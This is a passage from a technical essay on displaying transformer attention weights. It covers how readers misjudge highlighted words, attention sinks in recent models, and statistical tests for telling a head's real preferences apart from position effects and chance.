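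The paper doesn't report how much participants varied or whether each person used every tool. The accuracy figures look odd for averages of 20 people. All 40 figures, one for each combination of quality, tool and set of texts, correspond to a whole or half number of texts. For example, 85.87% of 230 reviews is 197.5. An average of 20 whole numbers would be a whole or half number only about one time in ten. The figures look more like averages of two results, so small differences in accuracy deserve little confidence.

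The task also differs from comparing words, because participants could succeed by noticing that the model had given little attention to an important sentence. In a separate case study, the model gave a comment a low rating for trust although its first sentence strongly supported the law. That sentence had a score of only 0.06 in the final rating step. The users then prompted the model to reason step by step, and average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 94%. They might have tried this without SAVIS, since asking for step-by-step reasoning is a common way to improve a prompt.

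### Other ways to summarise long passages

*Attention Atlas*, an interactive tool for exploring transformers, also has a score called inter-sentence attention, but defines it differently. Its score is the average share of one sentence's attention that goes to another, across all layers and heads and excluding special tokens. One strong weight in one head could therefore give two sentences a score of 0.90 in SAVIS and close to zero in Attention Atlas. A display with sentence scores has to state the formula as well as the name.

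Keeping the heads separate shows whether a head concentrates on one sentence or gives large weights to many, which a maximum over all heads would hide. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studied which sentences matter in a language model's written reasoning, and calculated how much attention each sentence received from each head. Some heads consistently focused on a few sentences, and the 16 most concentrated heads usually focused on the same ones. Switching off such heads reduced the model's accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen heads.

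Larger units, such as chapters, can also be useful, but they are a rough guide to content. *Attention Flows* (2026) added up the weights for each chapter while Qwen 3.5 (9b) summarised whole novels. The model attended only slightly more to the chapter it was summarising, with a correlation of 0.32 between a chapter's attention and its place in the summary. A reader who used chapter totals to find the source of a summary sentence would often open the wrong chapter.

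An inline display can give an overview without mixing heads. For the selected word and the displayed head, the program can add up the weights in each sentence and draw a small mark in the margin. The total is the share of that head's attention that goes to the sentence. Clicking the mark could take the reader to the sentence to compare the underlines. Longer sentences tend to get larger totals, so the mark's label should also give the largest single weight. For example, a sentence with one word at 0.20 and a sentence with 20 words at 0.01 each both total 0.20, but only the first has a word that stands out.

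## How readers misjudge marked words

Readers can misjudge a word's weight even when every mark matches the weight it represents. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested this with coloured words in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* and found that people's ratings depended partly on factors unrelated to the colour, such as word length.

### Words coloured at random

In the main experiment, 50 crowdworkers each read 150 short sentences from online reviews. The words had red backgrounds of varying strength, which supposedly showed how much each word mattered to a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. For one word in each sentence, the participants rated how important they thought it was to the model, from 1 to 7.

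A program gave every word a random score without using a model, and each participant saw different scores for the same sentence. A real model would tend to give "amazing" a large score in a review, but the word is also longer and more emotional than "was", so a high rating could come from its colour, length or meaning. With random scores, "amazing" is pale as often as it is dark, so if people still rate it higher than an equally red "was", the difference must come from the readers.

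Schuff and colleagues looked for differences between ratings of equally coloured words. They couldn't count mistakes, because nobody can say whether a medium red should get a 4 or a 5. Their statistical model fits a separate curve for each factor, such as colour or word length, and accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others.

### What changed the ratings

Colour had by far the largest effect, so the participants did read the marks. Five other things also mattered.

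Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from the larger coloured area behind longer words, but they leave the fall for future work. Area can't be the whole explanation, because it keeps growing after eight characters. *Scattertext* (2017), which presents a tool for comparing groups of texts, had already warned that longer words in word clouds look more important than they are. The document viewer in *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) still shades words by importance without correcting for their length, as the paper acknowledges.

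Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. A longer sentence usually contains a wider range of colours, which may make people reluctant to give a 7 when they can't tell whether they have seen the strongest red. The sentences had at most about 11 tokens, so it is unclear what would happen in a passage of 300 tokens.

Participants also gave the same red a lower rating when more words in the sentence were redder. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because other words had deeper shades. Another counted four levels of highlighting, saw that the word being rated had the third darkest, and chose 3.

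Participants rated strongly positive and strongly negative words higher than neutral ones. They seem to have partly answered an easier question, namely which words they would have used to judge the review themselves. One participant gave a 3 to a full stop with a red background, but wasn't sure why a full stop would be important.

Ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences. People may have held back at first to leave room for stronger colours later. The experiment deliberately had no practice round, and ratings were still rising at the last sentence.

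Some commenters also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. One wrote of a pale surname that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

The participant who gave the red full stop a 3 may have misperceived the colour, or may have seen it correctly and doubted that it meant importance. The ratings don't show which, because participants were asked to rate importance to the model, not colour. The distinction matters for an attention display because seeing a dark underline as pale is a mistake, while doubting that a dark underline under a full stop means much can be good judgement.

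### Which effects recurred

Schuff and colleagues ran two more experiments. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences, again with random colours, and the model's supposed task was fact-checking. In the other, 60 people saw English reviews with real scores from integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a model's output. Each person saw 50 sentences with the original colouring and 100 with two alternative displays.

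Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the set-up with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a fact-checking task. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw scores from SHAP, another method of estimating each word's contribution. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings. A dash means the analysis did not include that factor.

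| | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, real scores | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 25 | 60 | 64 | 36 |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drift over time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colour rank in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
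| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sentiment | Yes | – | No | – | – |

Word length is the only factor that mattered every time, though its effect was different in German, where words are longer. There, ratings levelled off at about 15 characters instead of falling after eight. Colour rank mattered in both experiments with real scores. The SHAP scores, at least, were spread much less evenly than random ones. Attention weights are also uneven, so colour rank could well matter in an attention display.

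A "No" is weaker evidence than a "Yes". The experiment with real scores on reviews had only 3,000 ratings with the original colouring, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Results for factors with a single "Yes" need to be replicated before anyone designs around them. The last "No" for capital letters comes from the results table in Jacovi and colleagues' paper, which gives a p-value of 0.71, although their text counts capital letters among the effects they reproduced with SHAP.

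Neither paper reports how many rating points most of these effects are worth, but the German results allow a rough estimate. The statistical model places the ratings on a continuous scale, where the boundaries between neighbouring ratings are about 1.7 units apart on average. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, or about a quarter of a point on the 1-to-7 rating scale. A word entirely in capitals gained about one point, but the margin of error runs from zero to more than two. A quarter of a point could change how a reader compares two words with similar shades, but not how they compare a dark word with a pale one.

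### Neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the colour of one word changes how people judge the word next to it. Their example is "York" in a sentence about a company with headquarters in New York. "York" is part of the same phrase as the word before it, "New", but not the word after it, "since".

Two words counted as a phrase if they formed a small grammatical unit and also occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia, as "ice hockey" and "Air Force" do. The analysis then tested whether a word's rating depended on how much redder or paler its neighbour was, after allowing for the word's own colour, its length and the other factors above. A neighbour can pull the rating towards its own colour, so that a word next to a dark one seems darker, which psychologists call assimilation. It can also push the rating away, so that the word seems paler, which they call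 contrast.

| Neighbour | Random colours | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Pulls, for words of medium colour | No clear effect |
| Left, not in a phrase | Pushes away | No clear effect |
| Right, same phrase | No clear effect | Pulls for pale words, pushes away for medium ones |
| Right, not in a phrase | Pushes away | No clear effect |

A simple explanation that fits the random colours is that people read "New York" as one unit, so "York" seems closer in colour to "New", but they compare unrelated words with each other, so the colours seem more different than they are. Jacovi and colleagues link this to earlier psychological research in which looking at the whole led to assimilation and looking at details led to contrast.

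The SHAP results fit it less well. None of the four rows has the same result in both columns, and the only neighbour with a clear effect under SHAP is the one that had none with random colours. Jacovi and colleagues think this may be because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. Having fewer participants could also explain it, and two of the three effects with random colours were only just significant, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.049. The researchers describe their study as a "proof of existence" that neighbouring words can influence a rating. It doesn't let a designer predict the direction of that influence in a new display.

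### Two words with equal weights

A reader selects "it" in the sentence "She chose ice hockey over the guitar because it was faster" to see whether "it" attends more to "hockey" or to "guitar". In this invented example, the two words have the same weight. The display shows weights as background colour on a linear scale that leaves out the first token, which has a weight of 0.20.

| Attended word | Weight | Strength of colour |
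|---|---|---|
| chose | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| ice | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| **hockey** | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| over | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| **guitar** | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| because | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| it | 0.04 | 0.17 |

"Hockey" and "guitar" both have six letters, no capitals and the same rank, so none of those factors favours either word. Their left-hand neighbours differ. "Ice" is darker than "hockey" and forms a phrase with it, so it should make "hockey" look darker. "The" is also darker than "guitar", but "the guitar" is probably too ordinary a pair to count as a phrase, so "the" should make "guitar" look paler. On the right, both words have a pale, unrelated neighbour that should make them look slightly darker. If the results for random colours hold here, "hockey" will seem to have more weight than "guitar".

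Readers may also take "it" to mean hockey from the sentence alone, because "faster" fits a sport better than an instrument. They may then see what they expect in the marked words.

If the SHAP results hold instead, the neighbours make no difference, because neither word has a right neighbour in the same phrase. Nobody has tested this sentence, and the studies don't show whether the combined effect would be large enough to notice. Readers can compare the two words directly by checking their exact weights.

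### Bars and corrected colours

The two alternative displays in the experiment with 60 people were meant to remove these effects. One replaced the colours with a bar for each word, drawn in an area separate from the text. All the bars had the same width, and the area's fixed top and bottom stood for 1 and 0.

With bars, word length no longer made a measurable difference, which supports the idea that the coloured area caused at least part of the problem. But the ranking of the words still mattered. This surprised Schuff and colleagues, because the fixed top and bottom should have given people something besides the neighbouring bars to compare with. Evidently, people don't always use a reference point that is on the screen. Ratings were also about 0.4 points lower overall with bars.

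The other display kept the colours but adjusted them to cancel the expected errors. It used the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how important a word would seem, then compared that with a reference:

b = u(s′, x) − u(s, x₀)

Here s is the word's original score, s′ is its adjusted score and x stands for its length, rank and other features. The function u predicts how important the word will seem, and x₀ is a fixed reference word in a reference sentence. If b is positive, people are likely to overrate the word, so the program makes it slightly paler, and if b is negative, the program makes it darker. The program has to go through the sentence many times in small steps, because changing one word's colour can change the rank of the others.

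In the published examples, the colour adjustments removed between 76% and 100% of the predicted error. Those predictions come from the model used to choose the adjustments, so the percentages show that the calculation works, not that readers see the words correctly. With real readers, ratings no longer drifted over time, but word length distorted them in a different way that Schuff and colleagues consider just as bad. It is also uncertain whether the adjustments removed the drift, because it was not statistically significant with the original colours in this experiment either. Overall, ratings rose by roughly 0.7 points.

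The choice of reference may have contributed to that rise. The program drew about 10,000 random combinations of features and used the one with the middle prediction as the reference. That combination described a 24.6-character word in a 4.1-word sentence, although the model's data excluded words of 20 characters or more.

Corrected colours would be a bad idea in an attention display even if they worked better. Two words with the same weight would have different shades, so the legend would be wrong for at least one of them. The different curves for English and German suggest that the right adjustment would also depend on the language and perhaps on the reader. Giving every mark the same width is simpler and doesn't change the colour scale.

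### What applies to underlined attention weights

In all five experiments, readers saw words marked with background colour and were asked how important a word was to the model. They were not shown underlines or attention from a selected word, or asked which of two words had the larger weight. Applying the results to an inline attention display is therefore partly guesswork, more so for some effects than for others.

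Word length is the factor most likely to mislead readers of underlined text, because longer words get longer underlines, although the extra coloured area is much smaller than with a full background. In font-size experiments by Alexander and colleagues, people were less accurate at picking the word in larger type when the two words had the same number of letters but different widths, at least when the font sizes were close. Accuracy did not suffer when the words had the same width but differed by three letters. Width therefore seems to matter more than the number of letters, which supports drawing all underlines the same length. That design is still worth checking, because a short line centred under a long word might look weak.

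Readers may also misjudge groups of words. Alexander and colleagues describe earlier work by Correll and others in which people estimated how many words in a text had a coloured background. Accuracy dropped sharply when one colour had more words but covered less area. A reader judging whether an attention head favours nouns or adjectives could make the same mistake if the nouns are longer.

Expectations probably influence readers equally whether the display uses underlines, backgrounds or bars. A reader who believes that "she" refers to the nurse has a reason to see a stronger mark on "nurse" in any of them. The wording of the question may matter more. "Which word has the larger weight?" leaves less room for opinion than "How important was this word to the model?", so expectations may have less effect when readers know they are comparing numbers.

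The effects of neighbouring words are the hardest to carry over to underlines. Underlines leave white space between the lines of text and can have gaps between words, which might weaken both the pull and the push. But if the underlines of "New" and "York" touch, they may look like one line with a single shade.

The participants were also crowdworkers who saw each sentence once. Engineers who use a display for weeks would have time to get used to its colours, and they can look up the exact weights. But they have stronger expectations about what the model should do.

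### Testing how accurately people read a display

No published study seems to have measured how accurately people compare attention weights marked in running text, rather than which marks they prefer. Little such research exists even on simpler displays. Felix and colleagues reviewed eight earlier papers on word clouds and found only one study that asked people to read a value from the display.

The work of Alexander and colleagues is the closest model. In their first experiment, 31 people saw clouds of made-up words and picked the larger of two highlighted ones. The sizes differed by one or two pixels, and the words had five or eight letters. Across their experiments on word length, average accuracy was mostly around 90% or higher. Pairs of equal size have no right answer, so they show the direction of a bias clearly. On these pairs, people picked the longer word 59% of the time, whereas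 an unbiased group would have picked it about half the time.

A test of an inline display could follow the same plan. The reader sees a passage with one word selected and two other words named below it, and chooses the one with the larger weight. The test varies three things:

| | Variations |
|---|---|
| Weights | 0.16 for one word; 0.16, 0.13, 0.11 or 0.08 for the other |
| Distance | On the same line, or five lines apart |
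| Word length | Longer word has the larger weight; same length; longer word has the smaller weight |

For the three unequal pairs of weights, this gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. The equal pair adds four, because its words can only have the same length or different lengths, at either distance. The test has three questions for each of the 22 combinations, or 66 in total.

The experimenter should choose the weights instead of using a model's weights for that passage, for the same reason that Schuff and colleagues used random scores. Evenly spread random numbers would look nothing like attention, so it is better to shuffle a real row of weights among the words, set the two weights being compared, and adjust the others slightly so that the row still sums to 1.

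Each passage should appear in two versions with the two weights swapped, each shown to different people. The words, their positions and the reader's expectations then stay the same, and only the right answer changes. Suppose 90% of people answer correctly when "nurse" has the larger weight and 70% when "doctor" does. Average accuracy is 80%, and the 20-point gap shows that something about the passage favours "nurse". Repeating the question with made-up words of the same lengths, like those in the word clouds, would show how much of the gap comes from meaning.

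#### Comparing the display with a table

An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without a comparison, so each person should also answer the same kinds of question using a plain table of words and weights. Half the people should start with the table and half with the display. This doubles the test to 132 questions. Mistakes with the table come from carelessness or misreading the question, so the table score is the best the display could realistically reach. If people get 97% right with the table and 80% with the underlines, accuracy is 17 points lower with the underlines. The time per question matters as well, because a display that is slightly less accurate but much faster may still be useful.

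With 60 participants, each combination would get 180 answers per display. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error would be about five points either way, or somewhat more because each person answers several similar questions. That sample is large enough to detect a large effect of word length, but not a difference of two or three points between two shades of purple.

Readers can't compare some pairs of words because the display gives both words the same shade. For example, if a linear scale ending at 0.16 is divided into four equal steps, with one shade for each, then 0.13 and 0.16 get the same shade. Readers can only guess which is higher, so the best they can score on average is 50%. These pairs need a separate score so that the display's lost detail isn't counted as reader error.

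A few very easy questions, such as comparing a weight of 0.40 with one of 0.02, can identify people who aren't paying attention. Alexander and colleagues did this with font sizes ten pixels apart. They also point out that online participants have different screens and lighting, which matters more for pale colours than for font size. Testing a smaller group in one room, all using the same screen, would be a useful check.

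#### Finding the largest weight

Picking the largest weight in a passage is a different task from comparing two weights. When Alexander and colleagues asked people to find the biggest word in a cloud, accuracy was lower when four other words were almost as big than when only one was. An attention display could have the same problem when a row has several similar weights, even if people compare any two of them well. A test of this would need some passages where one other weight is close to the largest and some where four are.

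A test could also ask people how many times larger one weight is than the other. If the true ratio is 2 and most people answer 1.4, they know which word has more weight but underestimate the ratio. People could be equally good at picking the larger weight on a linear scale and a square-root scale, but much better at estimating the ratio on one of them.

In a final round, participants could point at a word to see its exact weight. Almost everyone who did so would answer correctly, so the round would mainly be useful for measuring how many people answered without checking the weight.

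## Telling a real difference from the usual pattern

A reader selects "she" in "The doctor thanked the nurse because she" and sees a darker underline under "nurse" than under "doctor". The exact weights, invented here, are 0.18 for "nurse" and 0.09 for "doctor", so the reading is correct. But the head may give twice as much weight to the nearer noun in every sentence of this kind, in which case the difference has nothing to do with nurses or doctors.

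### Patterns that turn up in any text

Some heads weight words almost entirely by position. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found four heads that gave more than half of their attention to the previous token and five that gave more than half to the next one.

A head that attends to neighbouring tokens can seem to follow grammar, because related words are often neighbours. Vig and Belinkov scored each head in the small GPT-2 by how much of its attention connected grammatically related words. The best head scored 42%, but it simply attends to the previous token, which is grammatically related to the current one 42% of the time. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports the same problem. The heads that seemed to link nouns with pronouns, or verbs with subjects, had the striped pattern of heads that attend to neighbouring tokens.

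Other heads attend heavily to a particular kind of token. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half the attention goes to the separator marker. The marker appears twice in a typical passage of 128 tokens, so an even spread would give it less than 2%. Heads in the deepest layers attend heavily to full stops and commas, which may be why punctuation was always dark in the final layers of iScore's models.

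### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so they can't all be zero even when the head has no good match. In most left-to-right models, the head then puts the weight on the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

Clark and colleagues had already seen something similar in BERT. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Separators give more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other, which suggests that they don't collect information about the whole passage, since they should then attend widely. Clark and colleagues also calculated that, from layer 5 onwards, a small change in the weight on the separator would make very little difference to the model's output. They suggested that attending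 to the separator is a "no-op", a way for the head to do nothing.

Xiao and colleagues found sinks while trying to run models on endless text. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book to save memory, Llama-2-13B broke down as soon as the first tokens were gone. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. They think the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

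A sink can have a large weight and still contribute very little, because a head multiplies the weight by a third vector, the value vector, to get each word's contribution. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head has little effect unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

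A dark mark on the first token therefore often means that the head has little effect on the selected word. Leaving that token out of the colour scale hides this. If a head gives 0.96 to the first token, 0.02 to "nurse" and 0.01 to "doctor", "nurse" could get the darkest mark on the page. When Vig and Belinkov measured how widely heads spread their attention, they excluded any selected token that gave more than 90% to the first token. A display could show a warning at the same limit. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cautions against drawing conclusions only from the weights between words, in case attention to special tokens also matters. The display should still show the first token's share as a number.

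### What causes sinks

Sinks don't depend on meaningful text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads did so on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. They also trained small models with a replacement for softmax that doesn't require the weights to sum to 1, and these models developed no sinks. This supports the idea that the fixed total is at least part of the cause.

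Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are also useful. Each layer mixes information between tokens, and weight on the first token limits this mixing, which could otherwise make the tokens' vectors too similar. Larger models and longer texts should then need stronger sinks, and the evidence fits. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads have a strong sink in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. (These figures use a threshold of 0.8, which is why the first is so much lower than Gu and colleagues' 99%.) Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

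Papers from 2026 differ on how sinks form inside the model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to three interacting parts of GPT-2. Disrupting any one of them weakens, moves or removes the sink, yet other models that lack that part still have sinks. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that attention averages vectors, which leaves the first token's vector with a different spread of values from the rest. They created sinks at any position they chose by changing which tokens could attend to which, or by amplifying a token's vector. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) removed almost all of the sink in models of about one million parameters by changing only the training objective.

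These explanations may all be partly right, since the fixed total creates the need for a sink, and the sink can work differently in each model. The usual pattern can therefore differ too, so a reader needs to measure it in the displayed model rather than assume it from another.

The pattern can even change from passage to passage. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) found that the sink in Qwen3 formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others. So at layer 5, the first token could take most of the attention in one passage and little in another, which would shrink or enlarge all the other weights. The pattern can also depend on the start marker. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with this marker always in first place, and 91% of its heads had a sink. Without the marker, almost none did, and the model predicted text much worse. Passages for comparison should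 all include the marker or all omit it, whichever matches the model's training.

### Sinks in recent open models

Several developers now try to reduce sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes three approaches in recent open models: gates, an extra term in the softmax, and penalties during training.

A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so the head can contribute almost nothing without needing a sink. In Qiu, Wang and colleagues' *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), gates cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues did not get this effect in their tiny models, so it may depend on model size. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the gate acts after the softmax, so the weights still sum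 to 1. A gated head may therefore give "nurse" a weight of 0.60 while its gate is at 0.02. The display should show the gate's value next to the weight, because otherwise readers would see a dark underline from a head that is nearly off.

The gpt-oss models use the extra term. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it lets a head attend to no token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that such a term multiplies all the weights in a row by the same factor, so the ratio between two words' weights in that row stays the same.

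The extra term doesn't always remove the sink. When the company MiniMax tested one, the first token still received a lot of attention in several heads, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the final design leaves the term out.

| Model | Design | What to expect in a display |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Ordinary softmax | A dark first token in many heads, especially in the larger models |
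| Qwen3-Next | Gates | A paler first token, but dark marks from heads that are nearly off |
| gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash | Extra term in the softmax | Weights that sum to less than 1, and possibly still a dark first token |
| LongCat-Flash | Penalty during training | A paler first token |
| Kimi K3 | Gated attention in 24 layers, linear attention in 69 | No weights to show in 69 of the 93 layers |

In gpt-oss, every other layer can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. After the first 128 tokens of a passage, the first token is outside that window and can't be a sink in those layers.

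### Making an apparent lead disappear

To check whether the lead of "nurse" over "doctor" is unusual, you can compare it with a baseline from the same head. You can build the baseline by running the model on a few hundred other passages and recording the weights that pronouns give to nouns at the same distances. In the example, "nurse" is two tokens before "she" and "doctor" is five. If the head gives nouns an average of 0.17 at the first distance and 0.08 at the second, both words are 0.01 above average, and the lead of 0.09 equals the usual difference between nouns at those distances.

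The baseline should come from the same kind of text as the passage being displayed, because the usual pattern can differ between kinds of text. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found that BERT gives its special markers very little attention in program code but a great deal in Wikipedia text.

Vig and Belinkov's variability score is a quick way to screen heads. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a head's weights depart from their average for the same pair of positions. The previous-token head that seemed to track grammar scores 0.004, so its weights hardly depend on the words.

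The next step is to change the sentence. The weights in this table are also invented, and the last column is the weight on the nearer noun divided by the weight on the farther one.

| Sentence, with "she" selected | Nearer noun | Farther noun | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor thanked the nurse because she | nurse 0.18 | doctor 0.09 | 2.0 |
| The nurse thanked the doctor because she | doctor 0.17 | nurse 0.08 | 2.1 |
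| The doctor thanked the pilot because she | pilot 0.18 | doctor 0.09 | 2.0 |
| The doctor annoyed the nurse because she | nurse 0.17 | doctor 0.09 | 1.9 |

When the two nouns swap places, the larger weight goes to "doctor", which is now where "nurse" was. Replacing "nurse" with "pilot" also leaves the pattern unchanged. A replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original and be about as common, so that a difference in length or frequency can't affect the weight.

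The swap alone can't show that distance is the cause. In the first three sentences, "she" most naturally means the person who was thanked, and the noun for that person is also the nearer one, so a head that links pronouns to the people they refer to would give the same results. In the last sentence, the doctor annoyed someone, so "she" probably means the doctor, but "nurse" still gets almost twice the weight. This head seems to give more weight to the nearer noun whatever the sentence means.

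Logarithms make it possible to put a number on what is left. The log ratio of two weights, which is the difference between their match scores, stays the same when a sink takes more or less of the total. For "nurse" over "doctor", it is ln(0.18/0.09) = 0.69 in the first sentence and ln(0.08/0.17) = −0.75 after the swap. If position adds the same amount to the score of whichever noun is nearer, averaging the two cancels it out:

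(0.69 − 0.75) / 2 = −0.03

With position removed, "nurse" gets about 3% *less* weight than "doctor".

### Repeating the test over many sentences

A difference seen in one pair of sentences could be a fluke. Yeh and colleagues point out that most attention displays make people check a head's behaviour one input at a time, so checking more pairs needs a short program instead of an inline display.

Suppose a researcher writes 40 different sentences containing "nurse" and "doctor", makes a swapped version of each, and calculates the average above for each pair. The 40 results have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The margin of error is about 0.10, so the true mean probably lies between −0.08 and 0.12, which means "nurse" gets between 7% less and 12% more weight than "doctor". The original display, in which "nurse" had twice the weight, did not show this. If the mean were 0.40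 with the same spread, "nurse" would get at least a third more weight than "doctor" wherever it stood.

Each sentence pair counts as one result. Ten words selected from one passage are not independent results, because they share the same text and often the same sink. Yang and Song deal with this by resampling whole prompts. A program draws 40 pairs at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the means gives the margin of error. This method, called the bootstrap, also works when the results don't follow a bell curve.

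### The tests that iScore's users asked for

The chi-squared test that Coscia and colleagues mention needs counts, so its result depends on how someone turns the weights into counts. Suppose one model gives "nurse" a weight of 0.18 and another gives it 0.09. Treating these as 18 and 9 out of 100 gives a chi-squared value of 3.5, just under the usual cut-off of 3.8. Treating them as 180 and 90 out of 1,000 gives 35, far above the cut-off.

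Changing the multiplier would not fix this, because a single weight has no sampling error. Running the model again on the same sentence gives 0.18 again, apart from rounding. The uncertainty is about whether *other sentences* would show the same difference. A better way to compare two models is to calculate the log ratio for each sentence in both models, subtract one from the other, and bootstrap the differences.

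A sign-flipping test is another option. If the models don't differ, each sentence's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The program flips the signs at random 10,000 times and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the runs, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The other suggestion was to flag outliers with the interquartile range. This rule works reasonably well for data that follow a bell curve, but attention weights are heavily skewed because softmax stretches the gaps between high scores. Suppose a head's match scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and none is a real outlier. The rule would still flag about 11% of the weights, or 33 words in a 300-word passage. Applied to the logarithms of the same weights, it would flag about one high word and one low one.

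Even then, the rule compares each word only with the other words in its row, so it keeps selecting the first token. Comparing each weight with the head's baseline is more useful. If 410 of 1,000 nouns at the same distance in other passages have a larger weight than "nurse", then its weight of 0.18 is ordinary for this head. A display could mark only the words that exceed 99% of their baseline. In a 300-word passage, about three words would still be marked by chance, so each marked word would need further checking.

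### Searching through 144 heads

The calculations so far assume that the researcher chose the head before looking at the results. But people often click through the heads until one shows what they expected.

If no head in a model prefers "nurse" to "doctor", each result is like a coin toss, and any one head has about a 0.6% chance of favouring "nurse" in at least 16 of 20 sentences. With 144 independent heads, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them does so. If each head is tested at the usual 5% level, about seven of the 144 will pass by chance, as will about 800 of the 16,128 heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model. Real heads are not independent. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer tend to behave alike, so one sentence that happens to favour "nurse" can make a whole cluster of heads look convincing.

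The simplest protection is to search on one set of sentences and test on another. The researcher picks the best head on the first 20 sentences, then tests only that head on 20 new ones. If the head favoured "nurse" 16 times in the first set and 11 times in the second, the first result was probably luck. The researcher should fix the head, the measure and the size of difference that would count as a success before running the second set. Rizwan and colleagues did this for their planned tests of large models, so that they could not decide afterwards how to interpret the results.

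When there are too few sentences to split, shuffling the labels is an alternative. In each round, the program swaps "nurse" and "doctor" at random in some of the sentence pairs, uses the same swaps for every head, and records the best head's score. After 1,000 rounds, the best head's score with the real labels should be higher than at least 950 of the recorded scores. This test accounts for the number of heads searched and for similarities in how they behave.

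The best head also has to beat a simple rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, such as "ice" in "ice hockey", the best of BERT's 144 heads found the right word 70.4% of the time, compared with 70.2% for always choosing the next word.

Anyone who publishes a picture of one head should also show the results for the others. *Bias A-head?* (2023) charts the gender-bias scores of all 144 heads in each of two models, BERT and GPT-2. Most scores are close to zero and a few are much higher. A small grid of 12 layers by 12 heads next to an inline display could show each head's difference between "nurse" and "doctor" after the swap, so readers can see whether the head on the screen is typical or the most extreme of the 144.

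## Checking whether a heavily weighted word affects the output

Even if a head consistently gives more weight to "nurse" than to "doctor" in new sentences, including when the two nouns swap places, the model's output may not depend on "nurse". The head may pass on very little information from that word, or the rest of the model may not use what the head passes on.

### Weights and vector lengths

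A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector and adds up the results:

output = w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + … + wₙf(xₙ)

f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here xⱼ is the vector at attended word j, and wⱼ is the weight on that word. The function f converts xⱼ into the vector that the head adds to the selected word, using two matrices and an offset that the model learned in training. The size of a word's contribution is its weight times the length of f(x). (A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) The numbers in this example are invented:

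| Attended word | Weight | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| doctor | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

"Nurse" would get the darker underline, but "doctor" contributes twice as much.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these lengths in BERT on Wikipedia passages. In an average head, they typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times their mean, so a word with twice the weight of another will usually contribute more. But some heads vary much more, including one where the lengths themselves ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

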